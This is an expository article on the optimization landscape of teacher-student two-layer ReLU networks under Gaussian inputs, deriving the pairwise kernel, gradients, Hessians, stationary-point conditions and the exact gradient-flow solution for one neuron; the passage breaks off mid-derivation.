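# Gradient descent on teacher-student ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs: convergence and stationary points

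## The teacher-student problem and what counts as recovery

A teacher-student problem is a learning task with a known answer. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and produces the target outputs. A second network of the same form, the student, starts from different weights, which training adjusts to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Statistical physicists were analysing such pairs by the mid-1990s, and Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* that the setup remains a standard abstract model of learning.

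Training a network means minimizing a loss that has many local minima, and a method that only moves downhill could easily end in a poor one. In practice it often finds a good one. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, count this among the biggest mysteries of deep learning. In the teacher-student problem, we can ask exactly which starting weights lead the student to the teacher's weights, and where the student ends up otherwise.

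### The networks and the loss

A ReLU neuron (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) takes an input vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, forms the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x) = \max\{0,\; w \cdot x\}.$$

The hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to the weight vector $w$ divides the input space in two. The neuron outputs zero on one side, and on the other its output grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane. The direction of $w$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and its length determines how steeply the output grows. Doubling $w$ doubles the output, so a separate positive output weight would have the same effect as rescaling $w$. The basic model therefore sums its neurons with every output weight equal to 1, and it has no bias terms.

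The teacher has $k$ neurons with weights $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the student has $n$ neurons with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and the population loss is half the expected squared difference between their outputs:

$$L(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{ReLU}(v_j \cdot x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The expectation is over the standard Gaussian distribution, so the coordinates of $x$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. It averages over the whole distribution, so there is no training set and no sampling error. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, give the usual reason for using this population loss: it keeps the difficult geometry of the learning problem and leaves out the effects of finite data.

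Most authors assume the teacher weights have length 1, and many also assume they are orthonormal. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, omit the factor ½ from the loss, so their curvature constants are twice those for $L$.

When $n = k$ the parameterization is exact, a case that Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) call well-specified in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. When $n > k$ the student is over-parameterized, which here means that it has even one more neuron than the teacher. Practitioners usually use the word for a model with more parameters than the amount of data calls for.

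### Gradient descent and the points where it can stop

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the opposite way, with a step size set by a small number $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, \nabla_{w_i} L.$$

Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (2021) defines it by the differential equation that, in the present notation, reads

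$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\nabla_{w_i} L.$$

Along this flow the loss changes at the rate $-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so it falls as long as the gradient is not zero. Theorists like the flow because it removes the step size from the analysis, and gradient descent with small steps stays close to it over any fixed period of time.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss on any single input has one too, but averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths it out, as Li and Yuan (2017) remark in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*. This is because inputs fall exactly on a neuron's hyperplane with probability zero, and a small change in the weight vector $w$ tilts the hyperplane only a little. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir prove that the averaged loss is twice continuously differentiable wherever every student weight vector is nonzero. Where a weight vector is zero, the neuron has no hyperplane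 and the kink remains.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient vanishes. A function of two variables shows the main kinds:

$$g(a,b) = \tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac14 (b^2-1)^2.$$

It has local minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, where no nearby point is lower, and a strict saddle at $(0,0)$. A strict saddle is a stationary point with at least one direction of negative curvature. From $(0,0)$, the function rises in both directions along $a$ and falls in both directions along $b$. Gradient flow from any start with $b > 0$ converges to $(0,1)$, so that half-plane is the basin of this minimum. Only starts exactly on the line $b = 0$ converge to the saddle. This line has zero area, and for smooth functions in general, the starts that lead to strict saddles form a set of volume zero. A saddle can still slow down gradient flow that starts near this line. From $b = 0.001$, the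 distance to the line grows roughly like $e^t$, so the flow needs about seven units of time to get away from the saddle.

Adding $b/10$ to $g$ raises the valley at positive $b$ and lowers the other, but each still has a bottom. The higher bottom is now a spurious minimum, which is a local minimum that is not the lowest point. A student that starts in its basin stays there however long it trains. In the teacher-student problem the lowest possible loss is zero, so a spurious minimum is a local minimum with $L > 0$.

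A stationary point that is neither a minimum nor a strict saddle can still trap gradient flow. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, give the one-variable example $f(u) = u^4/4 + u^3/3$. Its derivative, $u^2(u+1)$, vanishes at $u = -1$, the true minimum, and at $u = 0$. The second point is not a minimum, since $f$ is negative just to its left, but the second derivative there is zero, so there is no direction of negative curvature. Gradient flow from every $u > 0$ converges to 0, even though $f$ has no spurious minimum. Ruling out spurious minima is therefore not enough to show that training succeeds. One must also show that the remaining stationary points are strict saddles or that the path avoids them. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, found a degenerate saddle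 of this sort, along with a non-differentiable point, in a closely related problem where the neurons of a ReLU network share one filter.

### What recovery means

Recovery means that the student weights converge to the teacher weights. Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, they can do so in any order. For orthonormal teachers Safran, Yehudai and Shamir determined every setting of the weights with zero loss. The student neurons fall into $k$ groups, one for each teacher neuron. Every neuron in group $j$ has a weight of the form

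$$w_i = \alpha_i v_j, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,$$

and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ within each group add up to 1.

When $n = k$, each group contains exactly one student, whose coefficient must be 1. There are therefore $k!$ solutions, one for each ordering, which means 2 solutions for two neurons and 720 for six. These solutions are isolated points, so the loss is not convex (bowl-shaped), because a convex function with two lowest points is equally low everywhere between them. For example, with two orthogonal teacher neurons, the point halfway between $(v_1, v_2)$ and $(v_2, v_1)$ gives both students the weight $(v_1+v_2)/2$, and the loss there is $\frac14 - \frac{1}{2\pi}$, or about 0.09.

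When $n > k$, the solutions form a continuum. For example, if the student has one extra neuron, $k-1$ student neurons can copy $v_1, \dots, v_{k-1}$ while the other two share the remaining teacher neuron, with weights $\alpha v_k$ and $(1-\alpha)v_k$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. These two neurons have their kink on the same hyperplane and their slopes add up to the teacher neuron's slope, so the output is identical for every $\alpha$. The definition of recovery for $n > k$ allows such splitting.

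Zero loss and recovery are equivalent for orthonormal teachers, but not for all teachers. For example, three teacher weights of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$ for any number $z$, reversing all three weights changes the network's output by $(v_1+v_2+v_3)\cdot x$, which is zero. A student with weights $-v_1, -v_2, -v_3$ therefore computes the teacher's function even though every weight is reversed. Zimmermann and colleagues use a similar identity to build exact fits for teachers at the corners of any regular polygon with an odd number of corners, with students at the corners and at the points opposite them. Such fits require linearly dependent teacher weights. Networks that compute the same function must have their kinks on the same hyperplanes, so each student weight is a positive or negative multiple of some teacher weight.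 The reversed parts leave a linear remainder that can cancel only if some nontrivial linear combination of the teacher weights is zero.

Experiments measure how often recovery occurs. Sandbrink and colleagues define the learnability of a teacher as the probability that a student reaches the global minimum. They estimate it from many random starts, counting a run as a success once its loss drops below $10^{-18}$. Safran and Shamir used a much higher threshold, $10^{-3}$. This made little difference, because none of their runs stopped at a loss between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$.

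### Why Gaussian inputs and a realizable target

The standard Gaussian distribution does not change under rotation. Rotating all the teacher and student weights together therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. The expected product of two ReLU neurons has a closed formula in the two lengths and the angle. The loss is a sum of these expected products, so it has a short expression that one can differentiate by hand.

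Symmetry also makes the input dimension less important than it seems. Safran and Shamir show that a spurious minimum they verified in $k$ dimensions remains one in any higher dimension if the weights are padded with zeros. Randomly drawn vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, so Safran and Shamir's results for orthonormal teachers carry over to nearly all random ones. Sandbrink and colleagues, however, object that random teachers hide large differences in difficulty. In their experiments, on networks with biases and output weights of both signs, success rates varied markedly with the arrangement of the teacher's neurons.

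The second assumption is that the target is realizable, meaning that some setting of the student weights gives zero loss. This holds whenever the teacher has the same form as the student and no more neurons. If training then stops at a positive loss, the cause is the optimization, not the network's size or the data.

Without the Gaussian assumption, gradient descent can fail even on a single neuron. Safran and Shamir recount earlier work showing that, on arbitrary finite datasets, one neuron can have many spurious minima, and the probability of starting in the basin of one is exponentially high in the dimension. Gradient descent can get stuck even with one data point. If the only input is $x = 1$ and the teacher weight is $v = 1$, every student with $w < 0$ outputs zero. Small changes to $w$ don't change this output, so the gradient is zero and the loss stays at ½. Under Gaussian inputs,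 a neuron with any nonzero weight vector is active on exactly half of the distribution, so it cannot output zero on every input.

### What is known, by number of neurons

Recovery results differ in how likely they make success from a random start. For one neuron, Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, proved recovery with probability just under one half from small random starts, and Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, raised this to high probability. For two neurons, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, proved recovery from all starts except a set of volume zero. For larger networks, much of the evidence is counts of successful runs, mostly with orthonormal teachers. Findings for these teachers don't always hold for others. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed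 a teacher with three neurons, of length 1 and at 0, 150 and 240 degrees in a plane, for which the loss has a spurious minimum however many neurons the student has. Extra student neurons do help with orthonormal teachers, though Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that some families of spurious minima turn into saddles after one or two neurons are added, while others may survive two.

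| Neurons | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One ($n = k = 1$) | No spurious minima; recovery with high probability | Safran and colleagues; Yehudai and Shamir |
| Two ($n = k = 2$) | For teacher angles up to 90 degrees, every stationary point with nonzero weights is a global minimum or a strict saddle; recovery from almost every start | Li and colleagues |
| Three to five ($n = k$) | Orthonormal teachers: experiments found no spurious minima, but there is no proof. Other teachers: spurious minima exist for at least one teacher with $k = 3$ | Safran and Shamir; Zimmermann and colleagues |
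| Six or more ($n = k$) | Spurious minima exist for orthonormal teachers; the share of runs that end in one grows from 0.3% at $k = 6$ to 94% at $k = 20$ | Safran and Shamir; Arjevani and Field |
| Extra students ($n > k$) | Orthonormal teacher with $k = 17$: about 13%, 59% and 99.6% of runs reach zero loss with 17, 18 and 19 students. For one planar teacher with $k = 3$, a spurious minimum persists at every $n$ | Huang and colleagues; Zimmermann and colleagues |

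## How angles determine the loss and its gradient

Multiplying out the square in the loss leaves a sum of terms, each the expected product of two neurons' outputs. Under Gaussian inputs this expected product has an exact formula. For weights $w$ and $v$ at an angle $t$, measured in radians from 0 to $\pi$,

$$K(w,v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)\big] = \|w\|\,\|v\|\,l(t), \qquad l(t) = \frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t}{2\pi}.$$

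### The expected product of two neurons

Only the part of $x$ that lies in the plane of $w$ and $v$ affects the two outputs. This part has two independent standard normal coordinates. In polar coordinates, its direction $\varphi$ is uniform on the circle, and its length $r$ is independent of $\varphi$, with $\mathbb{E}[r^2] = 2$. Let $\varphi = 0$ be the direction of $w$ and $\varphi = t$ the direction of $v$. The first neuron is active for $\varphi$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and the second for $\varphi$ between $t-\pi/2$ and $t+\pi/2$. Both are active on the arc from $t - \pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, which has length $\pi - t$. Therefore

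$$K(w,v) = \|w\|\,\|v\|\;\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{t-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi - t)\,d\varphi.$$

The integrand equals $\frac12\big(\cos t + \cos(2\varphi - t)\big)$, so the integral is $\frac12\big((\pi-t)\cos t + \sin t\big)$, and the formula follows.

Three angles show what $l$ measures when both weights have length 1:

- At 0 degrees the neurons are identical and $l = \frac12$. This is the mean squared output of one neuron, which is active on half of the inputs.
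- At 90 degrees $w\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ are independent, so the expected product is the product of the two mean outputs. Each mean is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives $l = 1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16.
- At 180 degrees no input activates both neurons, and $l = 0$.

Without the ReLU, the expected product of two neurons' outputs would be $\|w\|\|v\|\cos t$, which is zero for orthogonal weights and negative beyond 90 degrees. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their expected product is positive even when the weights are orthogonal. A student neuron that copies one teacher neuron therefore also reproduces a little of the others' output.

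The formula comes from work on kernel methods, which classify data by a measure of similarity between inputs. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, study a family of kernels that they introduced in 2009 to mimic infinitely wide networks with random Gaussian weights. Their integral averages over random weights for two fixed inputs. Swapping the roles of weights and inputs gives the integral used here, apart from a factor of 2 in their definition.

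The derivative of $l$ is

$$l'(t) = -\frac{(\pi - t)\sin t}{2\pi},$$

so $l$ falls steadily from 0 to 180 degrees and is flat at both ends. Near 0 it behaves like $\frac12 - \frac{t^2}{4}$. Near 180 degrees it is much flatter, behaving like $(\pi-t)^3/(6\pi)$, and at 170 degrees it is already down to about 0.0003.

### The loss as a sum over pairs

Write $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between student weight $w_i$ and teacher weight $v_j$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ for the angle between student weights $w_i$ and $w_j$. The loss is

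$$L = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} K(w_i,w_j) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} K(w_i,v_j) \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i,j=1}^{k} K(v_i,v_j),$$

or, with the lengths and angles written out,

$$L = \tfrac14\sum_i \|w_i\|^2 + \sum_{i<j}\|w_i\|\|w_j\|\,l(\gamma_{ij}) - \sum_{i,j}\|w_i\|\|v_j\|\,l(\theta_{ij}) + C.$$

The constant $C$ is half the teacher's mean squared output. For orthonormal teacher weights it equals $\frac{k}{4} + \frac{k(k-1)}{4\pi}$.

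Because $l$ decreases with the angle, the loss falls when a student weight turns towards a teacher weight and rises when two student weights turn towards each other. These effects oppose each other when several student neurons are near the same teacher neuron.

For example, if the two teacher weights are orthogonal and both student weights are at $(v_1+v_2)/2$, each student weight has length $1/\sqrt2$ and makes an angle of 45 degrees with both teacher weights. The student terms add up to $\frac12$, the student-teacher terms to $-(\frac34 + \frac1\pi)$, and the constant is $\frac12 + \frac{1}{2\pi}$. The total is $\frac14 - \frac{1}{2\pi}$, the value quoted earlier for the point halfway between the two solutions.

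When the directions of the student weights are fixed, the student's output is linear in their lengths, so the loss is a convex quadratic function of the lengths. Any direction of negative curvature must therefore rotate at least one student weight.

### Pull, push and turning

To differentiate $K(w,v)$ with respect to $w$, it helps to treat $l$ as a function of $\cos t$. Its derivative with respect to $\cos t$ is $(\pi-t)/(2\pi)$, which is also the share of inputs that activate both neurons. Let $\bar w = w/\|w\|$ and $\bar v = v/\|v\|$. The product rule gives

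$$\nabla_w K(w,v) = \|v\|\Big( l(t)\,\bar w + \frac{\pi-t}{2\pi}\,(\bar v - \cos t\,\bar w)\Big),$$

and after the cosine terms cancel,

$$\nabla_w K(w,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\Big( \|v\|\sin t\;\bar w + (\pi - t)\,v \Big).$$

Tian's *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* and Brutzkus and Globerson's *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* both derived this gradient in 2017.

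Student-teacher pairs enter the loss with a minus sign, so gradient descent moves $w$ along $+\nabla_w K(w,v)$. The first term of this gradient pushes $w$ outwards along its own direction. The second term pulls $w$ towards $v$, and the pull weakens as the angle grows. Tian calls the second term the mass term because its coefficient is the share of inputs that activate both neurons. Those inputs fill a wedge, and the first term corrects for this asymmetry. If they were spread evenly in all directions, the second term would be the whole gradient.

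Splitting the same gradient into parts parallel and perpendicular to $w$ separates growth from rotation. The parallel part is $\|v\|\,l(t)$, which is never negative, so a teacher neuron can only lengthen a student weight. The perpendicular part turns $w$ towards $v$ and has size $-\|v\|\,l'(t)$. For a teacher weight of length 1:

| Angle | Growth, $l(t)$ | Pull towards $v$, $\frac{\pi-t}{2\pi}$ | Push along $w$, $\frac{\sin t}{2\pi}$ | Turning, $\frac{(\pi-t)\sin t}{2\pi}$ |
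|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.378 | 0.375 | 0.113 | 0.265 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| 135° | 0.024 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The turning force is strongest at about 64 degrees and vanishes at 180 degrees, where a student neuron points directly away from a teacher neuron and gets no force from it. The angle changes at a speed equal to the turning force divided by $\|w\|$, so a student weight of length 0.01 turns a hundred times as fast as one of length 1 at the same angle. This is why training from small weights starts with fast rotation and little growth.

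The loss terms for pairs of student neurons have a plus sign, so all these effects reverse. Each student neuron pushes the others away from its direction and shortens them. This repulsion is proportional to the length of the neuron that causes it, so it is negligible among very short student weights.

### The equations for a stationary point

Adding up the pair gradients gives, for each student weight,

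$$\nabla_{w_i} L = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,w_j - \sum_{j=1}^{k} B_{ij}\,v_j,$$

with coefficients

$$B_{ij} = \frac{\pi - \theta_{ij}}{2\pi}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\pi-\gamma_{ij}}{2\pi} \;\; (i \ne j),$$

$$A_{ii} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\pi\|w_i\|}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\|w_j\|\sin\gamma_{ij} - \sum_{j}\|v_j\|\sin\theta_{ij}\Big).$$

A point with nonzero student weights is stationary exactly when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,w_j = \sum_{j=1}^{k} B_{ij}\,v_j \qquad \text{for every } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

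This is a system of $nd$ scalar equations. It is nonlinear because its coefficients depend on the angles, which depend on the weights. Safran and Shamir suspected that the solutions might have no analytical expression in general, so they approximated spurious minima numerically and then proved that actual spurious minima lay nearby. Li and colleagues solved the system completely for $n = k = 2$ and teacher angles up to 90 degrees.

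Taking the component of each equation along $w_i$ gives a simpler necessary condition:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|w_j\|\,l(\gamma_{ij}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\|v_j\|\,l(\theta_{ij}), \qquad \gamma_{ii} = 0.$$

For given angles, this is a linear system for the $n$ student lengths. Tian used it to eliminate the lengths, leaving conditions on the angles alone. This works if the matrix with entries $l(\gamma_{ij})$ is invertible. If two student weights are parallel, two rows of the matrix are equal, so the elimination fails and the equations constrain only the sum of the two lengths. Some stationary points with parallel students therefore form continuous families.

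The length condition also gives the loss at any stationary point. Multiplying the $i$-th equation by $\|w_i\|$ and adding over $i$ shows that the student-student products and the student-teacher products have the same total. Substituting this into $L$ leaves

$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{teacher output})^2\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{student output})^2\big].$$

A student at a spurious minimum thus has a smaller mean squared output than the teacher.

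### Curvature

The second derivatives determine whether a stationary point is a minimum or a saddle. Let $\bar n_{v,w}$ be the unit vector perpendicular to $w$, in the plane of $w$ and $v$, on the same side as $v$. Safran and Shamir derived the second derivatives of one pair:

$$H_1(w,v) = \frac{\partial^2 K}{\partial w^2} = \frac{\|v\|\sin t}{2\pi\|w\|}\Big(I - \bar w\bar w^\top + \bar n_{v,w}\bar n_{v,w}^\top\Big),$$

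$$H_2(w,v) = \frac{\partial^2 K}{\partial w\,\partial v} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\Big((\pi-t)I + \bar n_{w,v}\bar v^\top + \bar n_{v,w}\bar w^\top\Big).$$

The Hessian of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives) consists of $n \times n$ blocks of size $d \times d$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2} = \tfrac12 I + \sum_{j\neq i}H_1(w_i,w_j) - \sum_{j} H_1(w_i,v_j), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = H_2(w_i,w_j) \;\; (i \neq j).$$

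The matrix $H_1$ has eigenvalue 0 along $w$. For $t$ strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, all its other eigenvalues are positive, and the largest is $\|v\|\sin t/(\pi\|w\|)$, along $\bar n_{v,w}$. If only one student weight moves, the curvature along its own direction is therefore always $\frac12$. If it turns instead, other student neurons add curvature and teacher neurons subtract it. Both contributions are large when the student weight is short, because of the factor $1/\|w\|$. The off-diagonal blocks can also produce negative curvature, for example when two parallel student weights turn in opposite directions.

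### Where the loss is smooth

Parallel weights look like a problem for these formulas. The angle between two vectors has a kink where they are parallel, just as $|u|$ has one at $u=0$, and the vectors $\bar n_{v,w}$ are undefined there. The loss has no such kink. Li and colleagues show this by rewriting $l$ near $t=0$ as

$$l(t) = \tfrac12\cos t + \frac{\sin t - t\cos t}{2\pi}.$$

The cosine is a smooth function of the weights. The remainder is about $t^3/(6\pi)$, and the cube of a distance has continuous first and second derivatives even where the distance is zero. The remainder is cubic because, when two weights are nearly parallel, the share of inputs that activate only one of the neurons is proportional to $t$. On those inputs, $w\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ are both of order $t$, so their product is of order $t^2$. Near 180 degrees, $l$ consists of a cubic term alone, so the same argument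 applies.

The loss is therefore twice continuously differentiable, even at parallel and opposite weights, except where a weight is zero. In the Hessian, $H_1$ tends to zero in both cases, while $H_2$ tends to $\frac12 I$ for parallel weights and to zero for opposite ones. So gradient flow has exactly one solution from any starting point with nonzero weights, for as long as no student weight reaches zero.

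Third derivatives of the loss fail to exist where two student neurons have the same weights. Safran and Shamir needed bounds on third derivatives for their computer-assisted proof, so they checked that the small ball around each candidate minimum contained no point where two student weight vectors were identical or any was zero.

At a zero weight even the gradient breaks down. Take one student and one teacher neuron with $\|v\|=1$, and let $w$ shrink to zero along a fixed direction $e$ at angle $t$ to $v$. The gradient of the loss tends to

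$$-\frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin t\; e + (\pi-t)\,v\big),$$

which depends on $e$. It is $-v/2$ if $w$ approaches zero from the direction of $v$, and zero if it approaches from the opposite side. The loss itself is continuous at $w=0$, with slope $-l(t)$ in the direction $e$. It falls in every direction except exactly opposite to $v$, where the slope is zero and the loss rises quadratically. A convergence proof therefore has to show separately that the weights do not run into zero.

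### What rotational symmetry gives

The lengths and angles in these formulas depend only on inner products between weights. These inner products form three matrices:

$$Q_{ij} = w_i\cdot w_j, \qquad R_{ij} = w_i\cdot v_j, \qquad T_{ij} = v_i\cdot v_j.$$

The teacher fixes $T$, so the loss is a function of the student-student overlaps $Q$ and the student-teacher overlaps $R$. Since $Q$ is symmetric, the two matrices have $n(n+1)/2 + nk$ distinct entries. With two student and two teacher neurons, there are 7 for any input dimension $d$. The dimension matters only because it can limit which combinations of overlaps are possible, and it imposes no limit once $d \ge n+k$.

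Gradient flow reduces in the same way. Put the student weights into the rows of a matrix $W$ and the teacher weights into the rows of $V$, and let a dot stand for the rate of change over time. The flow is $\dot W = BV - AW$, and multiplying by $V^\top$ and $W^\top$ gives

$$\dot R = BT - AR, \qquad \dot Q = BR^\top + RB^\top - AQ - QA.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ depend only on $Q$, $R$ and $T$, so these equations are self-contained. Huang and colleagues integrate equations of this kind numerically instead of tracking the weights, following a method that physicists introduced in the 1990s under the name of order parameters. They also find the stationary points by setting both rates to zero. This gives exactly the stationary points of the loss, because the loss is constant when $Q$ and $R$ are, and along gradient flow the loss is constant only where the gradient is zero.

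Now split $W$ into a part inside the span of the teacher weights and a part $W_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The term $BV$ lies inside the span, so

$$\dot W_\perp = -A\,W_\perp.$$

The teacher weights affect the outside part only through $A$ and never move a student weight out of the span, so if all student weights start in the span, they stay there. At a stationary point, $A W_\perp = 0$, so the student weights can have a nonzero part outside the span only if $A$ is singular.

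The same matrix $A$ determines whether a minimum remains a minimum when the input dimension increases. Safran and Shamir show that padding all weights with $m$ zeros keeps the Hessian's existing eigenvalues and adds $m$ copies of the eigenvalues of $A$. If $A$ is positive definite, a minimum with a positive definite Hessian in $k$ dimensions therefore remains a minimum in every higher dimension. Otherwise, it could become a saddle when the first dimension is added.

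Theorem 2 of *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* states that when $d \ge k+2$, stationary points with at least one student weight outside the teacher's span form continuous families, so they are never isolated. The proof uses rotations that leave every teacher weight in place. Applying such a rotation to the student weights does not change the loss, so it maps stationary points to stationary points. Because the space perpendicular to the teacher weights has at least two dimensions, these rotations can vary continuously, and some of them move any student weight that has a part outside the span. If that space has only one dimension, the argument gives only a mirror image of each stationary point.

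Along such a family the loss is constant, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero. The theorem doesn't establish whether the other eigenvalues are positive, so these points could be minima or saddles. Tian suggests that the theorem explains why flat minima are common in practice. That seems doubtful for successful runs in this model, because the solutions with zero loss lie inside the teacher's span, where the theorem does not apply.

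These results require rotationally symmetric inputs, but not necessarily Gaussian ones. Multiplying an input by a positive number $r$ multiplies both network outputs by $r$ and the squared error by $r^2$. For any rotationally symmetric distribution, the length of $x$ is independent of its direction, so the loss equals the Gaussian loss times $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/d$. Inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ therefore give the same loss as Gaussian inputs, with the same minima and saddles. For inputs without this symmetry, the formulas are at best approximate. Tian tested the gradient formula on inputs with coordinates uniform between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$ and found that, up to an overall scale, it worked well in high dimension, but did not prove this.

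## One neuron: why the angle shrinks and the student recovers the teacher

With one student neuron and one teacher neuron there is no repulsion between students, and gradient flow has an exact solution. Let the teacher weight $v$ have length 1, and let the student weight $w$ have length $r$ and make an angle $t$ with $v$. Since $t$ is the angle, $\tau$ stands for training time in this section. The loss is

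$$L = \frac{r^2}{4} - r\,l(t) + \frac14.$$

The gradient always lies in the plane of $w$ and $v$, so $r$ and $t$ describe the whole path in any input dimension.

### The length and angle equations

Splitting the gradient into its parts along $w$ and perpendicular to it gives

$$\frac{dr}{d\tau} = l(t) - \frac r2, \qquad \frac{dt}{d\tau} = -\frac{(\pi-t)\sin t}{2\pi r}.$$

The second rate is negative at every angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, so the angle falls throughout training.

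For the student to recover the teacher, the angle must fall to zero without the weight first shrinking to zero. The length equation shows that the weight can't shrink to zero. The length $r$ grows whenever $r < 2l(t)$, and $l(t)$ rises as the angle $t$ falls, so $r$ never drops below the smaller of its starting value and $2l(t_0)$, where $t_0$ is the starting angle. It also never exceeds the larger of its starting value and 1, because $l$ is at most $\frac12$. Because the length stays between these bounds, the angle keeps falling toward zero. Then $l(t)$ approaches $\frac12$ and the length approaches 1, so $w$ converges to $v$.

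The same equations give the stationary points. The angle is stationary only at 0 and 180 degrees. At 0 degrees, the length is stationary only at $r=1$, where $w=v$. At 180 degrees, $l$ is zero and $dr/d\tau = -r/2$, so there is no stationary point with nonzero length, and a student that starts exactly opposite to the teacher shrinks towards the origin. These starting points form a single ray, which has volume zero in two or more dimensions. In one dimension the ray is half of the line, so a student that starts with the wrong sign never recovers the teacher.

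The remaining point is the origin, which the previous section showed is non-smooth and not a minimum. Software has to assign the ReLU some slope at zero. If that slope is 0, a student at the origin never moves. If it is 1, the gradient at the origin is $-v/2$, and one step with learning rate 2 takes the student exactly to $v$. Yehudai and Shamir, in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, note that some earlier convergence proofs rely on starting exactly at the origin and do not extend even to nearby starting points.

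### Direction before length

Combining the two equations gives

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\ln(r\sin t) = \frac{\sin t}{2\pi r} - \frac12, \qquad \frac{d}{d\tau}\ln(\pi - t) = \frac{\sin t}{2\pi r}.$$

The two rates differ by exactly $\frac12$, so $r\sin t/(\pi-t)$ decays like $e^{-\tau/2}$. Substituting this into the angle equation leaves an equation for $t$ alone, with the solution

$$\cot t = \cot t_0 + \frac{e^{\tau/2}-1}{\pi C}, \qquad r = C e^{-\tau/2}\,\frac{\pi-t}{\sin t}, \qquad C = \frac{r_0\sin t_0}{\pi-t_0}.$$

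Take a student that starts with length $r_0 = 0.1$ at a right angle to the teacher. Its angle at first falls at $0.25/0.1 = 2.5$ radians per unit of time, while its length grows at only $0.159 - 0.05 \approx 0.11$. The solution simplifies to $\cot t = 5(e^{\tau/2}-1)$:

| Time $\tau$ | Angle | Length | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.100 | 0.237 |
| 0.1 | 75.6° | 0.114 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 35.2° | 0.218 | 0.170 |
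| 1 | 17.1° | 0.373 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 6.6° | 0.613 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 1.0° | 0.913 | 0.002 |

The student completes more than half of its turn while its length is still below 0.22. The loss falls mostly later, as the length grows in a direction that is already nearly right. Near $v$, the angle and the length error both shrink like $e^{-\tau/2}$, and the loss shrinks like $e^{-\tau}$.

The loss is far from convex along this path. By the curvature formulas in the previous section, the curvature at the start in the direction the student turns is $\frac12 - \frac{1}{0.1\pi}$, or about $-2.7$. This negative curvature is harmless because it speeds up the student's turn towards the teacher.

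A bad start delays the student, but not by much. If the student starts at a right angle to the teacher with length 0.1, it reaches 45 degrees at $\tau \approx 0.36$. With length 100 it takes until $\tau \approx 10.6$, because the long weight must shrink before it can turn at a reasonable speed. This delay grows like the logarithm of the starting length. If the student starts with length 0.1 and only 0.01 radians from the direction opposite the teacher's, it takes about 7 units of time to reach a right angle, and its length is then only about 0.005. This delay grows like the logarithm of the inverse distance from the opposite direction.

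### Tian's ball around the teacher

The earliest guarantee in this setting used the distance to the teacher instead of the angle. Theorem 5 of *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* covers starts in the ball $\|w - v\| < \|v\|$. Tian shows that

$$V(w) = \tfrac12\|w-v\|^2$$

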